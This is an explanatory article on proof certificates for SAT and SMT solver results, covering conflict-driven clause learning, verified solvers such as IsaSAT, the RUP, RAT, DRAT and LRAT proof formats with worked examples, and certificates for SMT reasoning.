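# Proof certificates for untrusted SAT and SMT solver results

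## What solvers answer and why "unsatisfiable" needs a certificate

A SAT solver is a program that takes a logical formula whose variables can only be true or false and decides whether some choice of values makes the formula true. This is called the Boolean satisfiability problem. Chip designers use SAT solvers to look for faults in circuits, programmers to look for bugs, and mathematicians to settle questions with too many cases to check by hand. The solvers are large, heavily optimised programs with bugs of their own, so since the 2010s many of them have written a proof certificate along with the answer. The certificate is a log of reasoning steps that a separate, much smaller program, called a checker, can go through to confirm the answer.

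### Formulas and clauses

A literal is a variable, such as x, or its negation, written ¬x and read "not x". A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), so it is true as soon as one of its literals is. Solvers take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is a list of clauses that must all be true together. The three clauses

x ∨ y,  x ∨ ¬y,  ¬x ∨ y

make a satisfiable formula, since every clause is true when x and y both are. Adding a fourth clause, ¬x ∨ ¬y, changes that. Two variables allow four assignments of values, each of the four now makes one clause false, and the formula is unsatisfiable.

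Nobody knows a method that decides every such formula quickly. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved the problem NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But many formulas that come up in practice are far easier than the worst case, and solvers now handle some with millions of variables.

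### How a solver searches

Trying every assignment in turn is practical only when there are very few variables. Solvers avoid most of this work by unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the solver sets the remaining literal to true. This may force a literal in another clause, and so on. *CaDiCaL 3.0* (Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dress code: anyone wearing a tie must wear a shirt, everyone must wear a tie or a shirt, and nobody may wear both. Without a tie, the second rule forces a shirt. With a tie, the first rule requires a shirt and the third forbids it. This is a conflict, which means that all the literals in some clause are false.

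Propagation usually stops before every variable has a value. The solver then guesses a value for some variable (a "decision") and propagates again. When it meets a conflict, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. It then undoes some of its guesses and continues. Practitioners call this procedure conflict-driven clause learning.

The solver needs two rounds on the four-clause formula. Suppose it first guesses that x is false. The clause x ∨ y then forces y to be true, which makes x ∨ ¬y false, so the solver learns the one-literal clause x. Now x must be true without any guessing, ¬x ∨ y forces y to be true, and ¬x ∨ ¬y is false. There is no guess to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

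The loop is simple, but everything around it makes a current solver hard to trust. A solver learns thousands of clauses a second and throws most of them away, using rules of thumb to guess which will be useful. Between searches it rewrites the formula, dropping redundant clauses and eliminating variables. CaDiCaL, a widely used solver, grew from 46,000 lines of C++ in version 2.0 to 64,000 in version 3.0. The additions help it solve more problems. Pollitt and colleagues ran both versions on the 400 problems of the 2025 SAT Competition, the field's regular contest, and version 3.0 solved 326 while version 2.0 solved 307.

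An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver answers the same question for formulas that also involve numbers, arrays, functions and the like. In the usual design, which Philipp (2026) outlines in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a SAT solver treats a statement such as x > 0 as a plain variable, and specialised procedures supply clauses that hold for numbers, for instance that x > 0 and x < 0 are never both true. A certificate must also justify these extra clauses.

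### The asymmetry between the two answers

When a solver answers "satisfiable", it also prints the assignment it found. Anyone can check the assignment in one pass through the clauses by confirming that each contains a true literal. This check doesn't depend on how the solver found the assignment or how buggy the solver is.

"Unsatisfiable" means that every one of the 2^n assignments to a formula's n variables makes some clause false. For 100 variables, a small formula by current standards, a machine that tried a billion assignments a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A solver instead uses learned clauses to rule out large blocks of assignments, but the answer "unsatisfiable" includes none of that reasoning, so there is, in Philipp's phrase, "nothing to inspect".

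Unfortunately, people often act on an "unsatisfiable" answer. To look for a flaw in a design, engineers write a formula that combines a description of the design with the statement that something goes wrong. A satisfying assignment then gives them a concrete failure, an input they can try on the real system. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such input exists, and the design passes. Philipp lists security analyses whose strongest results are all of this negative kind, such as the absence of timing leaks in a piece of hardware or of attacks on a protocol. Engineers can discover that a "satisfiable" answer is wrong by trying the supposed failure, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer leaves a real flaw in place and gives everyone a reason to stop looking for it.

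Optimisation solvers have the same problem, because calling a solution the best means claiming that no better one exists. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) mentions matching kidney donors with recipients as one use of such solvers, and cites several reports of solvers wrongly claiming optimality or unsatisfiability.

### Testing the solver, or proving it correct

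There are broadly three ways to gain confidence in an answer that nobody can inspect: test the solver, prove it correct, or have it produce evidence with each answer.

Testing requires inputs whose correct answers are already known. Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah observe in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that such inputs are often hard to find, since nobody would need the program if the answers were easy to get. Their example is LEDA, a library of algorithms whose test for planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges) contained an error that was discovered only after years of intensive use. Solver developers do test extensively. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2024) describe in *CaDiCaL 2.0* a tool that makes random sequences of calls to the solver and shortens any sequence that fails. They recommend running it with built-in checkers that examine every clause the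 solver learns, so this testing already involves checking the solver's steps.

Running two solvers and comparing their answers gives only limited assurance. Fleury (2024) argues in *SAT solvers* that a compiler bug can produce a wrong answer, that many solvers have very similar propagation code, and that it would be hard even to define "independent" solvers.

Proving the solver correct would guarantee its answers on all inputs. This can be done in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, where people write a proof about a program and a small kernel checks every step. Mathias Fleury and colleagues built IsaSAT this way. It has a machine-checked theorem that it always stops and never gives a wrong answer, though it may return "unknown" if its arrays grow too large. In *Porting IsaSAT to LLVM (and Inprocessing)*, Fleury and Lammich argue for this approach on the grounds that the theorem covers every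 input with no further work, whereas someone has to check a certificate for each formula, and some solving techniques do not fit the existing certificate formats. IsaSAT ran into this format problem during a SAT Competition, when a simplification that Fleury had proved correct led it to print certificates that the checkers rejected, although its answers were right.

Verified solvers have been slower than unverified ones. Fleury and Lammich (2023), in *A more Pragmatic CDCL for IsaSAT and targetting LLVM (Short Paper)*, ran verified solvers on the problems of the 2022 SAT Competition, with 5,000 seconds and 7 gigabytes of memory per problem. Biere (2023) ran Kissat, a leading unverified solver, on the same problems in a separate experiment, so the last row of the table is only roughly comparable with the others.

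| Solver | What the machine-checked proof covers | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| CreuSAT | "unsatisfiable" answers only | 37 |
| IsaSAT, original version | both answers, and that it stops | 40 |
| IsaSAT, after a change of target language | the same | 98 |
| IsaSAT, with simplification during search | the same | 166 |
| Kissat (2021 variant) | nothing | 284 |

IsaSAT's fourfold gain is impressive, and verified code can even win on easier problems. At the 2021 EDA Challenge, which had a limit of 200 seconds per problem, IsaSAT beat every unverified solver it competed against, the first such victory according to the University of Twente (2021). At the 2022 SAT Competition, where the limit was 5,000 seconds, it finished last. Fleury (2021) advised users to choose another solver, such as Kissat, unless they needed the extra trust or could not spare the resources to check proofs.

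Fast solvers are hard to prove correct partly because they use low-level tricks. For example, they store their clauses one after another in a single block of memory. This is easy to program, but a proof in Isabelle has no control over where data sits in memory, so Fleury had to model the whole store as one giant array and reason about positions in it. Simplification is even harder to verify. The 2023 version of IsaSAT omits variable elimination, which Biere and colleagues call arguably the most effective simplification technique. Eliminating a variable changes which assignments satisfy the formula, so the solver must repair any assignment it finds afterwards, and the correctness theorem has to cover that repair.

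The proofs are also dauntingly long. IsaSAT's run to about 200,000 lines and take about two hours to recheck. *CreuSAT* (Skotåm, 2022) needed only about 4,000 lines in all, roughly three of proof for each line of program, but it guarantees less. Its theorem does not establish that the solver ever stops, and its proof relies on unverified SMT solvers. Even IsaSAT's theorem does not cover the code that reads the input file.

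Verification now takes less effort because AI systems can write formal proofs. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) had a coding agent write a tiny SAT solver and its correctness proof in the proof assistant Rocq, which was considerably faster than writing both by hand. The proof file was still more than 7,000 lines long, and Spiwack guessed that the proofs had cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program. He also complained that current agents write slow code. As he says, this is one small experiment, and his solver is far simpler than Kissat. *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq* (2026) also covers only an abstract model of solving and explicitly excludes highly optimised solvers. Philipp instead had AI agents write verified checkers, including all of the proofs, while the solvers stayed untrusted. Easier proofs may well narrow the gap in the table,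 but they also make it easier to verify checkers, which are far smaller than solvers.

### Evidence with every answer

Vandesande and colleagues consider formal verification the most straightforward remedy for solver bugs, but say it tends to slow solvers down, and their speed is what made them useful. They prefer to leave the solver unverified and have it produce a proof of each answer as it runs.

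The general idea is older than SAT solving. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces it to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described a partial check for multiplication. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted it as a principle of software design after the planarity bug in their library LEDA. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w, which is evidence that makes it easy to see that y is correct for x. A checker reads all three and accepts or rejects.

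The standard example of a certifying program tests whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its points can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program prints only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also prints the colouring, which the checker verifies by looking at each line once. If the answer is no, it prints a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, so the starting point would need to be both red and green. To accept the "no", a user only has to understand why such a loop rules out a colouring. The user doesn't need to know the further theorem that every graph without such a colouring contains an odd loop.

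An accepted witness proves the particular answer even if the algorithm itself, and not just its code, is wrong or too intricate for the user to follow. A rejected witness doesn't prove the answer wrong, since the fault may lie only in the witness, but the user discards the answer either way. Witnesses also improve testing, because any input can serve as a test, even if nobody knew its answer beforehand. Checkers are usually much simpler than the programs whose output they check, so formally verifying the checker is often feasible when verifying the program is not.

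McConnell and colleagues also proved that any deterministic program can be made certifying, in a weak sense, with at most a constant-factor slowdown. They call the construction artificial, and it requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which is hard to get for a solver. The practical task is to find a natural witness for each problem.

The witness for a satisfiable formula is the satisfying assignment. For an unsatisfiable formula, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp explain in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* that the only material available is the clauses the solver learned at its conflicts. Listed in order, these clauses form an argument in which each clause follows from the formula and the clauses before it. The last is the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. The certificate for the four-clause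 formula above has two lines, the clause x and then the empty clause, and a checker can confirm both by unit propagation without guessing.

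## How DRAT and LRAT proof logs work

With the two-line certificate for the four-clause formula, the checker has to work out why each clause follows. If a certificate instead spelled out every inference, checking would be trivial, but the solver would have far more to record. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes low overhead for solvers and fast checking as two aims behind the successive formats. Researchers took more than a decade to achieve both.

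### From resolution proofs to lists of clauses

*Proofs for Satisfiability Problems* (Heule and Biere, 2015) distinguishes resolution proofs, which spell out the inferences, from clausal proofs, which list only clauses. Both date from 2003, when the solver zChaff introduced resolution proofs and the solver BerkMin introduced clausal ones.

Resolution is a rule for combining two clauses. If one contains x and the other contains ¬x, then their remaining literals, joined by "or", form a clause that must be true whenever both original clauses are. If x is false, another literal in the first clause must be true, and if x is true, another literal in the second must be. Three resolution steps refute the formula with the clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y. The first two clauses give x, the last two give ¬x, and combining x with ¬x gives the empty clause.

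Resolution proofs are easy to check. *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations* defines a format in which each record holds the numbers of the two clauses being resolved, the variable removed and the resulting clause. A program can check each record on its own, with a fixed number of memory registers, however long the proof is. Van Gelder wanted a checker simple enough for people to verify by reading it, since otherwise each program would need another program to verify it.

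Resolution proofs can be very long, and Van Gelder's checker processed some of up to 1,611 gigabytes. To find out why, Heule, Hunt and Wetzler ran the solver PicoSAT on problems from the 2009 SAT Competition in *Trimming while Checking Clausal Proofs*. Each useful learned clause typically had 300 to 400 references to earlier clauses. A solver has to keep such references in memory as it runs, because there is no way to know in advance which will matter, and on several problems this multiplied PicoSAT's memory use by 100. Some solver techniques are also hard to express as resolution steps. For example, many solvers shorten a clause just after learning it, and putting the resolution steps for the shorter clause into a valid order takes extra work.

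Clausal proofs avoid all this because the solver writes each clause to disk when it learns it and keeps no record of where the clause came from. Heule and colleagues needed about 40 lines of code to add such logging to Glucose, then one of the fastest solvers. In 2013 the SAT Competition made certificates mandatory in its tracks for unsatisfiable problems and accepted either kind of proof. Heule and Biere report that every entrant in those tracks chose clausal proofs.

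### RUP, the test for learned clauses

To check a clausal proof, a program needs a test that each listed clause passes. The basic one is reverse unit propagation (RUP). A clause C passes the RUP test for a list of clauses F if setting every literal of C to false and then propagating through F leads to a conflict. In symbols:

F ∧ ¬C ⊢₁ ⊥

Here ¬C stands for "all literals of C are false", ⊥ for a conflict, and ⊢₁ for derivation by unit propagation alone.

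A clause C that passes the unit propagation check must follow from F. Suppose some assignment made every clause of F true and C false. It would have to agree with every value that propagation forces, so it would make some clause of F false, contradicting the assumption. Many clauses that follow from F still fail the check, because deriving them requires guesses and case distinctions, which unit propagation does not make.

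Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, illustrate their certificates with a formula of eight clauses and four variables. Numbered in the order of the input file, the clauses are:

```
1:   x1 ∨  x2 ∨ ¬x3          5:  ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ ¬x4
2:  ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨  x3          6:   x1 ∨  x3 ∨  x4
3:   x2 ∨  x3 ∨ ¬x4          7:  ¬x1 ∨  x2 ∨  x4
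4:  ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨  x4          8:   x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x4
```

The clause x1 ∨ x2 passes the RUP test for this formula. If x1 and x2 are false, clause 1 forces x3 to be false and clause 6 forces x4 to be true, which makes all three literals of clause 3 false.

A solver could learn this clause by guessing that x1 is false and then that x2 is false. The same propagation would lead to the same conflict, which the solver would trace to the two guesses. The RUP test for x1 ∨ x2 repeats the solver's propagation.

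The same is true of every clause that a solver learns from a conflict. The solver starts from the clause whose literals are all false. Each literal is false either because of a guess or because another clause forced it. The solver can replace a forced value with the values that forced it, and it repeats this until it chooses to stop. Propagation from the remaining values leads to the conflict, so the learned clause forbids that set of values. In the RUP test, the checker assumes exactly those values, the same clauses force the same values as in the solver, and the conflict returns. The checker may go through the clauses in a different order, but it still reaches a conflict, because propagation only adds values and a clause that can force a value can still do so later unless a conflict occurs first.

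Van Gelder credits Beame and colleagues with the general proof, from 2004, and adds that it also covers the shortening of learned clauses. A shorter clause corresponds to a different place to stop replacing values, so the solver can print it without its derivation.

### RAT, for clauses that do not follow

Some techniques add clauses that don't follow from the formula. For example, the formula a ∨ b has three satisfying assignments, and adding ¬a ∨ ¬b removes the one in which both variables are true. The new clause therefore doesn't follow from a ∨ b, but the enlarged formula is still satisfiable. A certificate's steps only need to keep a satisfiable formula satisfiable. If they all do, and they end in the empty clause, then the original formula was unsatisfiable.

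The checker tests such clauses for the resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT) property. It takes one literal p of the new clause C, called the pivot, and finds every clause D that contains ¬p. C passes if, for each such D, the clause combining C with every literal of D except ¬p passes the RUP test. If no clause contains ¬p, C passes automatically.

Adding C is safe because any assignment that satisfies the formula either satisfies C already or can be changed to satisfy both. If the assignment makes C false, every literal of C is false, including the pivot p. Flipping the value of p's variable makes p true, and therefore C. The flip can only falsify clauses that contain ¬p. For any such clause D, the RAT test ensures that the formula implies that some literal of C or some literal of D other than ¬p is true. Every literal of C was false before the flip, so D had a true literal besides ¬p. That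 literal can't be p, which was false, so it belongs to a different variable and stays true after the flip. Every clause of the old formula therefore remains true.

In the small example, with ¬a as the pivot, the proof takes the assignment where a and b are both true and sets a to false, leaving b true.

Every non-empty clause that passes RUP also passes RAT, since assuming that more literals are false cannot remove a conflict. A checker therefore tries the faster RUP test first.

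Most of what a solver does needs only RUP. Variable elimination, for instance, adds clauses that follow by resolution and then deletes the old ones. RAT becomes necessary when a solver invents variables. Heule and Biere give an example with these clauses:

a ∨ d,  a ∨ e,  b ∨ d,  b ∨ e,  c ∨ d,  c ∨ e

Together they state that a, b and c are all true or that d and e are both true. A technique called bounded variable addition introduces a new variable f to record which, and replaces the six clauses by five:

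f ∨ a,  f ∨ b,  f ∨ c,  ¬f ∨ d,  ¬f ∨ e

This replacement shortens the formula by only one clause, but the same method reduces a ten-by-ten grid of 100 clauses to 20. No clause of the old formula contains f, so none of the five new clauses can follow from it by resolution. The first three pass RAT on the pivot f because no clause yet contains ¬f. For ¬f ∨ d, with pivot ¬f, the checker must examine the three clauses that contain f. Resolving them with ¬f ∨ d gives a ∨ d, b ∨ d and c ∨ d, which are already in the formula. The clause ¬f ∨ e passes in the same way, and the solver can then delete the original six clauses.

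RAT also covers the addition of blocked clauses, such as ¬a ∨ ¬b above, and extended resolution, a proof method in which a new variable serves as an abbreviation for "a and b". Heule and Biere name symmetry breaking (ruling out mirror images of solutions), reasoning about counts, and Gaussian elimination on equations as techniques that RAT can express only awkwardly. Stronger proof rules make some of these techniques easier to express.

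### DRAT: additions and deletions

DRAT stands for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology". A DRAT certificate is a list of clauses to add and clauses to delete. The checker starts with the formula and applies the certificate line by line, adding a clause only if it passes RUP or RAT for the clauses present at that moment. The certificate succeeds if the checker adds the empty clause, which must pass RUP because it has no literal to serve as pivot.

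*The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) gives the exact syntax. Numbers stand for variables, a minus sign means "not", and 0 ends a clause, so "-1 2 4 0" is ¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x4. A "d" at the start of a line marks a deletion. In an addition, the first literal is the pivot, so the order of the literals can affect whether the checker accepts the clause, even though it doesn't change the clause's meaning.

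Deletions need no checking, because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Proofs include them mainly for speed, since a checker that kept every clause the solver had deleted would have to propagate through a much larger list than the solver did. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler introduced deletion lines for this reason in *Bridging the Gap Between Easy Generation and Efficient Verification of Unsatisfiability Proofs*, and cut checking time about tenfold on harder problems. Their format, DRUP, restricted additions to RUP clauses.

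With RAT, deletions can also affect whether a certificate is valid. RAT requires a check for every clause that contains ¬p, so deleting one of those clauses may allow a later addition that would otherwise fail. Deleting a clause never helps a later clause pass RUP.

The certificate for the eight-clause formula has four lines:

```
-1 0
d -1 2 4 0
2 0
0
```

It adds ¬x1, deletes clause 7, adds x2 and adds the empty clause.

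The first line fails the RUP test. Setting x1 to true leaves two open literals in each of clauses 2, 5 and 7, so nothing follows. The checker turns to RAT, with ¬x1 as the pivot, and has to deal with the three clauses that contain x1. In each case it sets x1 to true and the other literals of the clause to false:

| Clause containing x1 | Values assumed | Propagation | Clause left with no true literal |
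|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 true, x2 false, x3 true | clause 7 forces x4 to be true | 5 |
| 6 | x1 true, x3 false, x4 false | clause 2 forces x2 to be false | 7 |
| 8 | x1 true, x2 true, x4 true | clause 2 forces x3 to be true | 5 |

All three end in a conflict, so the checker may add ¬x1. A mathematician could assume ¬x1 without loss of generality because the eight clauses form four pairs of opposites (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8). Reversing every value in a solution would therefore give another solution, and one of the two would make x1 false.

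Once x1 is false, clause 7 is true and no longer useful, so the certificate deletes it. Clauses 2 and 5 are no longer useful either, and a version of the certificate on the web page *DRAT-trim* deletes all three.

The remaining lines need only RUP. To check x2, the checker assumes that x2 is false. Since x1 is already false, clause 1 forces x3 to be false and clause 6 then forces x4 to be true, which makes clause 3 false. To check the empty clause, the checker assumes nothing. With x1 false and x2 true, clause 8 forces x4 to be false and clause 6 then forces x3 to be true, which makes clause 4 false, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

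### How drat-trim checks backwards

A solver prints every clause it learns, and many contribute nothing to the final contradiction. The usual DRAT checker, drat-trim, works backwards through the certificate to avoid the effort that a top-to-bottom check would waste on these clauses. Goldberg and Novikov described this idea in 2003, and Heule and colleagues made it practical in drat-trim's predecessor.

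The program first reads through the certificate, without testing the clauses, until it reaches the final conflict, and marks the clauses involved in it. It then works backward one line at a time, removing each clause that a line added and restoring each clause that a line deleted. It skips added clauses that aren't marked, and tests each marked one against the clauses that came before it, marking those that produce the conflict in that test. According to Heule and Biere, the program can skip more than half of the added clauses in most proofs.

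Propagation can usually reach a conflict through different sets of clauses, and the choice affects how many clauses drat-trim must check later. Because drat-trim doesn't need to check clauses that stay unmarked, it propagates through marked clauses first and uses the others only when the marked ones force nothing further.

When the check ends, the marked input clauses form an unsatisfiable subset of the formula, which is often useful in itself because it points to the source of the contradiction. The marked additions, with new deletion lines where clauses are no longer needed, form a smaller proof, hence the "trim" in DRAT-trim.

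Backward checking can't start until the solver has finished, and it is hard to spread over several processors because the checker discovers which clauses matter only as it goes. It also makes the checker more complicated. To find unit clauses quickly, the checker needs the same sort of pointer structures that solvers use, and it also needs code for marking clauses and undoing steps. Heule and colleagues acknowledge that such a program is harder to trust or prove correct, and drat-trim has had soundness bugs.

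The checker also departs from the definition of DRAT by ignoring instructions to delete one-literal clauses. Heule explains that this keeps the program simpler and faster. It can also make the checker reject a valid certificate or accept an invalid one, so the checker prints a warning. Ignoring these deletions does not in itself make the solver's answer unreliable, because a certificate that passes is still a correct proof once the ignored lines are removed.

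### LRAT: telling the checker where to look

In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp argued that a checker had to be as simple as possible to be both fast and formally verified. In their format, GRIT, each added clause comes with the numbers of the clauses that produce the conflict, in the order in which they force values. A working checker for it fits in 25 lines of Python. GRIT supports deletions but not RAT.

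Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, added RAT and called the result LRAT, for "linear RAT". An added clause has a number, then its literals, a 0, a list of hints and another 0. A deletion line names clauses by their numbers. The certificate for the eight-clause formula becomes:

| DRAT | LRAT |
|---|---|
| `-1 0` | `9 -1 0 -1 7 5 -6 2 7 -8 2 5 0` |
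| `d -1 2 4 0` | `9 d 7 0` |
| `2 0` | `10 2 0 9 1 6 3 0` |
| `0` | `11 0 9 10 8 6 4 0` |

The third line adds clause 10, which consists of x2, with the hints 9, 1, 6 and 3. The checker sets x2 to false and looks up these clauses in turn. Clause 9 (¬x1) makes x1 false, clause 1 makes x3 false, and clause 6 makes x4 true. Every literal in clause 3 is then false, which is a conflict. In the last line, clauses 9 and 10 make x1 false and x2 true, clause 8 makes x4 false, clause 6 makes x3 true, and clause 4 is the conflict.

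The first line is longer because it is a RAT step. The "-1" before the first 0 is the literal ¬x1. After that 0, a negative number refers to a clause that contains the opposite of the pivot, so the second "-1" starts the check for clause 1, and the positive numbers that follow are the hints for that check. The line contains the three rows of the earlier table: clause 1 with hints 7 and then 5, clause 6 with hints 2 and then 7, and clause 8 with hints 2 and then 5. The "9" at the start of the deletion line is only a label that keeps the lines in order.

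RAT shortens this proof slightly. Cruz-Filipe and his co-authors also give a RUP-only certificate for the same formula, which adds five clauses (x1 ∨ x2, x1 ∨ x3, x1, x2 and the empty clause) instead of three.

The complete checking procedure is short. The version below is the algorithm of Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, slightly rearranged to make it easier to read. "Reject" ends the whole check.

```
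CHECK(formula, certificate)
  active := the clauses of the formula, numbered 1, 2, 3, ...
  for each line of the certificate
    if it is a deletion line
      remove the clauses it names from active
    otherwise it adds a clause C with number n and some hints:
      V := the values that make every literal of C false
      if PROPAGATE(V, hints before the first negative one) finds no conflict
        if C is empty, reject
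        p := the first literal of C
        for each clause D in active that contains ¬p
          if V makes a literal of D other than ¬p true, skip this D
          find the negative hint for D; if there is none, reject
          W := V, plus values making all of D except ¬p false
          if PROPAGATE(W, hints that follow it) finds no conflict, reject
      add C to active under the number n
      if C is empty, accept
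  reject

PROPAGATE(V, hints)
  for each clause number i in hints
    if clause i is not in active, reject
    R := the literals of clause i that V does not make false
    if R is empty, report a conflict
    if R has two or more literals, reject
    extend V so that the one literal in R is true
  report no conflict
```

The checker may skip a clause D that has another true literal. It would otherwise set the rest of D to false and look for a conflict, and setting the true literal to false is already a conflict.

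### What the hints save

A DRAT proof gives the checker only a starting point for testing each clause. The checker has to search all the active clauses for one that forces a value, then search again with the new value, and so on. Many of the values it finds are irrelevant to the conflict. Cruz-Filipe and his co-authors note that a single added clause may require thousands of such propagations. Good data structures avoid rescanning the entire list each time, but the checker must still search. RAT steps can take even more work because they may need a separate search for every clause that contains ¬p. In the worst case, the time to check a DRAT certificate grows with the cube of its size, according to the triples paper by Heule and colleagues.

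With LRAT there is no search for unit clauses. A RUP line with four hints requires four look-ups, even if the formula has ten million clauses. In the notation of Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, where ℓ is the length of the line, m the number of active clauses and c the length of the longest one, the cost of checking a line that passes by RUP is at most of the order of

ℓ · (log m + c · log c)

The number of active clauses, m, appears only inside a logarithm, which comes from looking up clauses by number. For a RAT line, the bound has an extra factor of m because the checker searches all active clauses for those containing ¬p. If the number of lines n grows and everything else stays fixed, the worst case is n² · log n for a certificate with only RAT steps and about n · log n for one with only RUP steps.

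Checking a DRAT certificate typically takes about twice as long as solving the problem, while checking an LRAT certificate takes negligible time by comparison, according to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2021).

Hints also let a checker test the lines of a certificate separately, even in parallel, if every step is a RUP step and each hint refers to an input clause or an earlier line. Philipp's verified checker does this by spreading the lines over several processors. If it finds a RAT step, which depends on the entire set of active clauses, it goes back to checking in sequence.

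### Why the source of the hints does not matter

A solver that prints DRAT doesn't supply the hints, so the original solution was to have drat-trim add them. Drat-trim has to find the conflict for each clause anyway, so it can record which clauses it used. The solver writes a DRAT file, drat-trim converts it into a trimmed LRAT file, and a small verified program checks that file against the original formula. The solver and drat-trim are large and unverified, but neither has to be correct for the answer to be correct.

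The checker tests whether a hinted clause forces a value by looking up the clause, crossing out its false literals and counting those that remain. Suppose a faulty converter mixed up clauses 5 and 6 in the first line of the example, so that the hints for clause 1 read "7 6" instead of "7 5". After clause 7 has made x4 true, the checker looks up clause 6, which is x1 ∨ x3 ∨ x4. None of its literals is false, so three remain, and the checker rejects the certificate even though the formula is still unsatisfiable.

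Omitting hints doesn't get an invalid step accepted either. In a RAT step, a converter might omit a clause for which the check would fail, so the checker itself searches for the clauses that contain ¬p and rejects the step if one of them needs a hint and has none. That scan accounts for the extra factor of m in the checking time of a RAT line, and without it the checker would have to trust the converter to list every relevant clause.

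A converter such as drat-trim can produce a valid LRAT certificate from an invalid DRAT proof. If the solver logged a clause that fails the check, but the final conflict doesn't depend on it, drat-trim leaves the clause out and the rest is a valid proof. The LRAT certificate then shows that the solver's answer was right, even though the solver had a bug.

Van Gelder had used the same division of labour with resolution proofs. Untrusted programs expanded each RUP step into resolution steps, and his simple checker verified the result. Part of the conversion ran on shell scripts that he said he would never trust. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, classifies a component as trusted if a fault in it could produce a false theorem. The solver and the tools around it are untrusted because a fault in them can at most make the check fail. The checker itself must be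 correct, which is why it is given a machine-checked proof of correctness.

### Other hinted formats, and solvers that write LRAT themselves

GRAT is another hinted format, which Philipp describes as similar to LRAT and which also has a fast verified checker. FRAT, by Baek and colleagues, lies between DRAT and LRAT. The solver includes hints when it has them available and omits them when they would be inconvenient to work out, and a converter adds the missing hints to produce LRAT. A FRAT file ends with a list of the clauses still active when the solver stopped, so the converter can start its backward pass without first reading the file from the beginning.

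In 2016 the designers of LRAT thought that making solvers print it directly would take too much time and memory and might require complicated code. Szeider notes that CaDiCaL now writes LRAT itself, so no converter is necessary, and a checker can read the lines through a pipe while the solver is still running. With factoring (its form of bounded variable addition) switched off, CaDiCaL produces certificates without RAT steps, and none of the refutations that Szeider checked contained any. The certificates for rewriting a formula before the main search, for example to break its symmetries, still used RAT steps.

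## Certificates for SMT solvers

An LRAT certificate can justify only the SAT part of an SMT solver's reasoning. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones et al., 2026) gives an example from program verification that needs several other kinds of reasoning. A loop goes through a list `a` of integers, and the variable `ub` holds an upper bound on the elements seen so far. The programmer claims that every iteration preserves this property. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, sends an SMT solver a formula describing an iteration that breaks it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the claim holds.

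Suppose every element before position i is at most ub, and the round replaces ub by ub′, the larger of ub and a[i]. If the property now fails, some position from 0 to i holds an element greater than ub′. The solver names such a position j₀ and splits the proof into two cases. If j₀ < i, the assumption about all elements before i applies to j₀, so a[j₀] ≤ ub ≤ ub′. Otherwise i ≤ j₀ < i + 1, and since j₀ is an integer, it equals i. Equal positions hold equal elements, so a[j₀] = a[i] ≤ ub′. Both cases contradict a[j₀] > ub′.

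### What a certificate has to justify

Only the split into cases is ordinary SAT reasoning. The step from i ≤ j₀ < i + 1 to j₀ = i uses a theory lemma, a clause that holds because of what its symbols mean. The step from equal positions to equal elements uses another. Applying a "for all" statement to j₀ produces a quantifier instance, which follows from the formula but has no counterpart in a SAT proof. j₀ is a new symbol, and statements about it don't follow from the formula. They are harmless only if the symbol appears nowhere else, so the checker has to confirm that it is new.

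Solvers also change the formula before searching. They put arithmetic terms into a standard form, remove if-then-else expressions, eliminate variables and convert the result into clauses. A certificate that starts from those clauses proves only that the clauses are unsatisfiable. A further proof must show that if the clauses are unsatisfiable, the original formula is also unsatisfiable.

### A complete certificate in eight steps

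Z3 and cvc5 are the main SMT solvers in program verification. Philipp extended Z3 to write certificates that combine LRAT-style hints with steps for theories. His smallest example is a query that consists of a = b, p(a), and not p(b), where p is an arbitrary property. The query is unsatisfiable because equal things have the same properties. In the table, N stands for the term "not p(b)" and E for "p(a) = p(b)".

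| Step | Clause | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = b | part of the query |
| 2 | p(a) | part of the query |
| 3 | N | part of the query |
| 4 | ¬N ∨ ¬p(b) | meaning of "not" |
| 5 | ¬p(b) | RUP, hints 3 and 4 |
| 6 | E ∨ ¬(a = b) | congruence |
| 7 | ¬E ∨ ¬p(a) ∨ p(b) | meaning of "=" between truth values |
| 8 | empty clause | RUP, hints 1, 2, 6, 7 and 5 |

The solver treats every compound term as a separate Boolean variable, so the certificate needs steps 4 and 7 to connect that variable to the parts of the term. The checker compares the clauses in these steps with 16 fixed templates.

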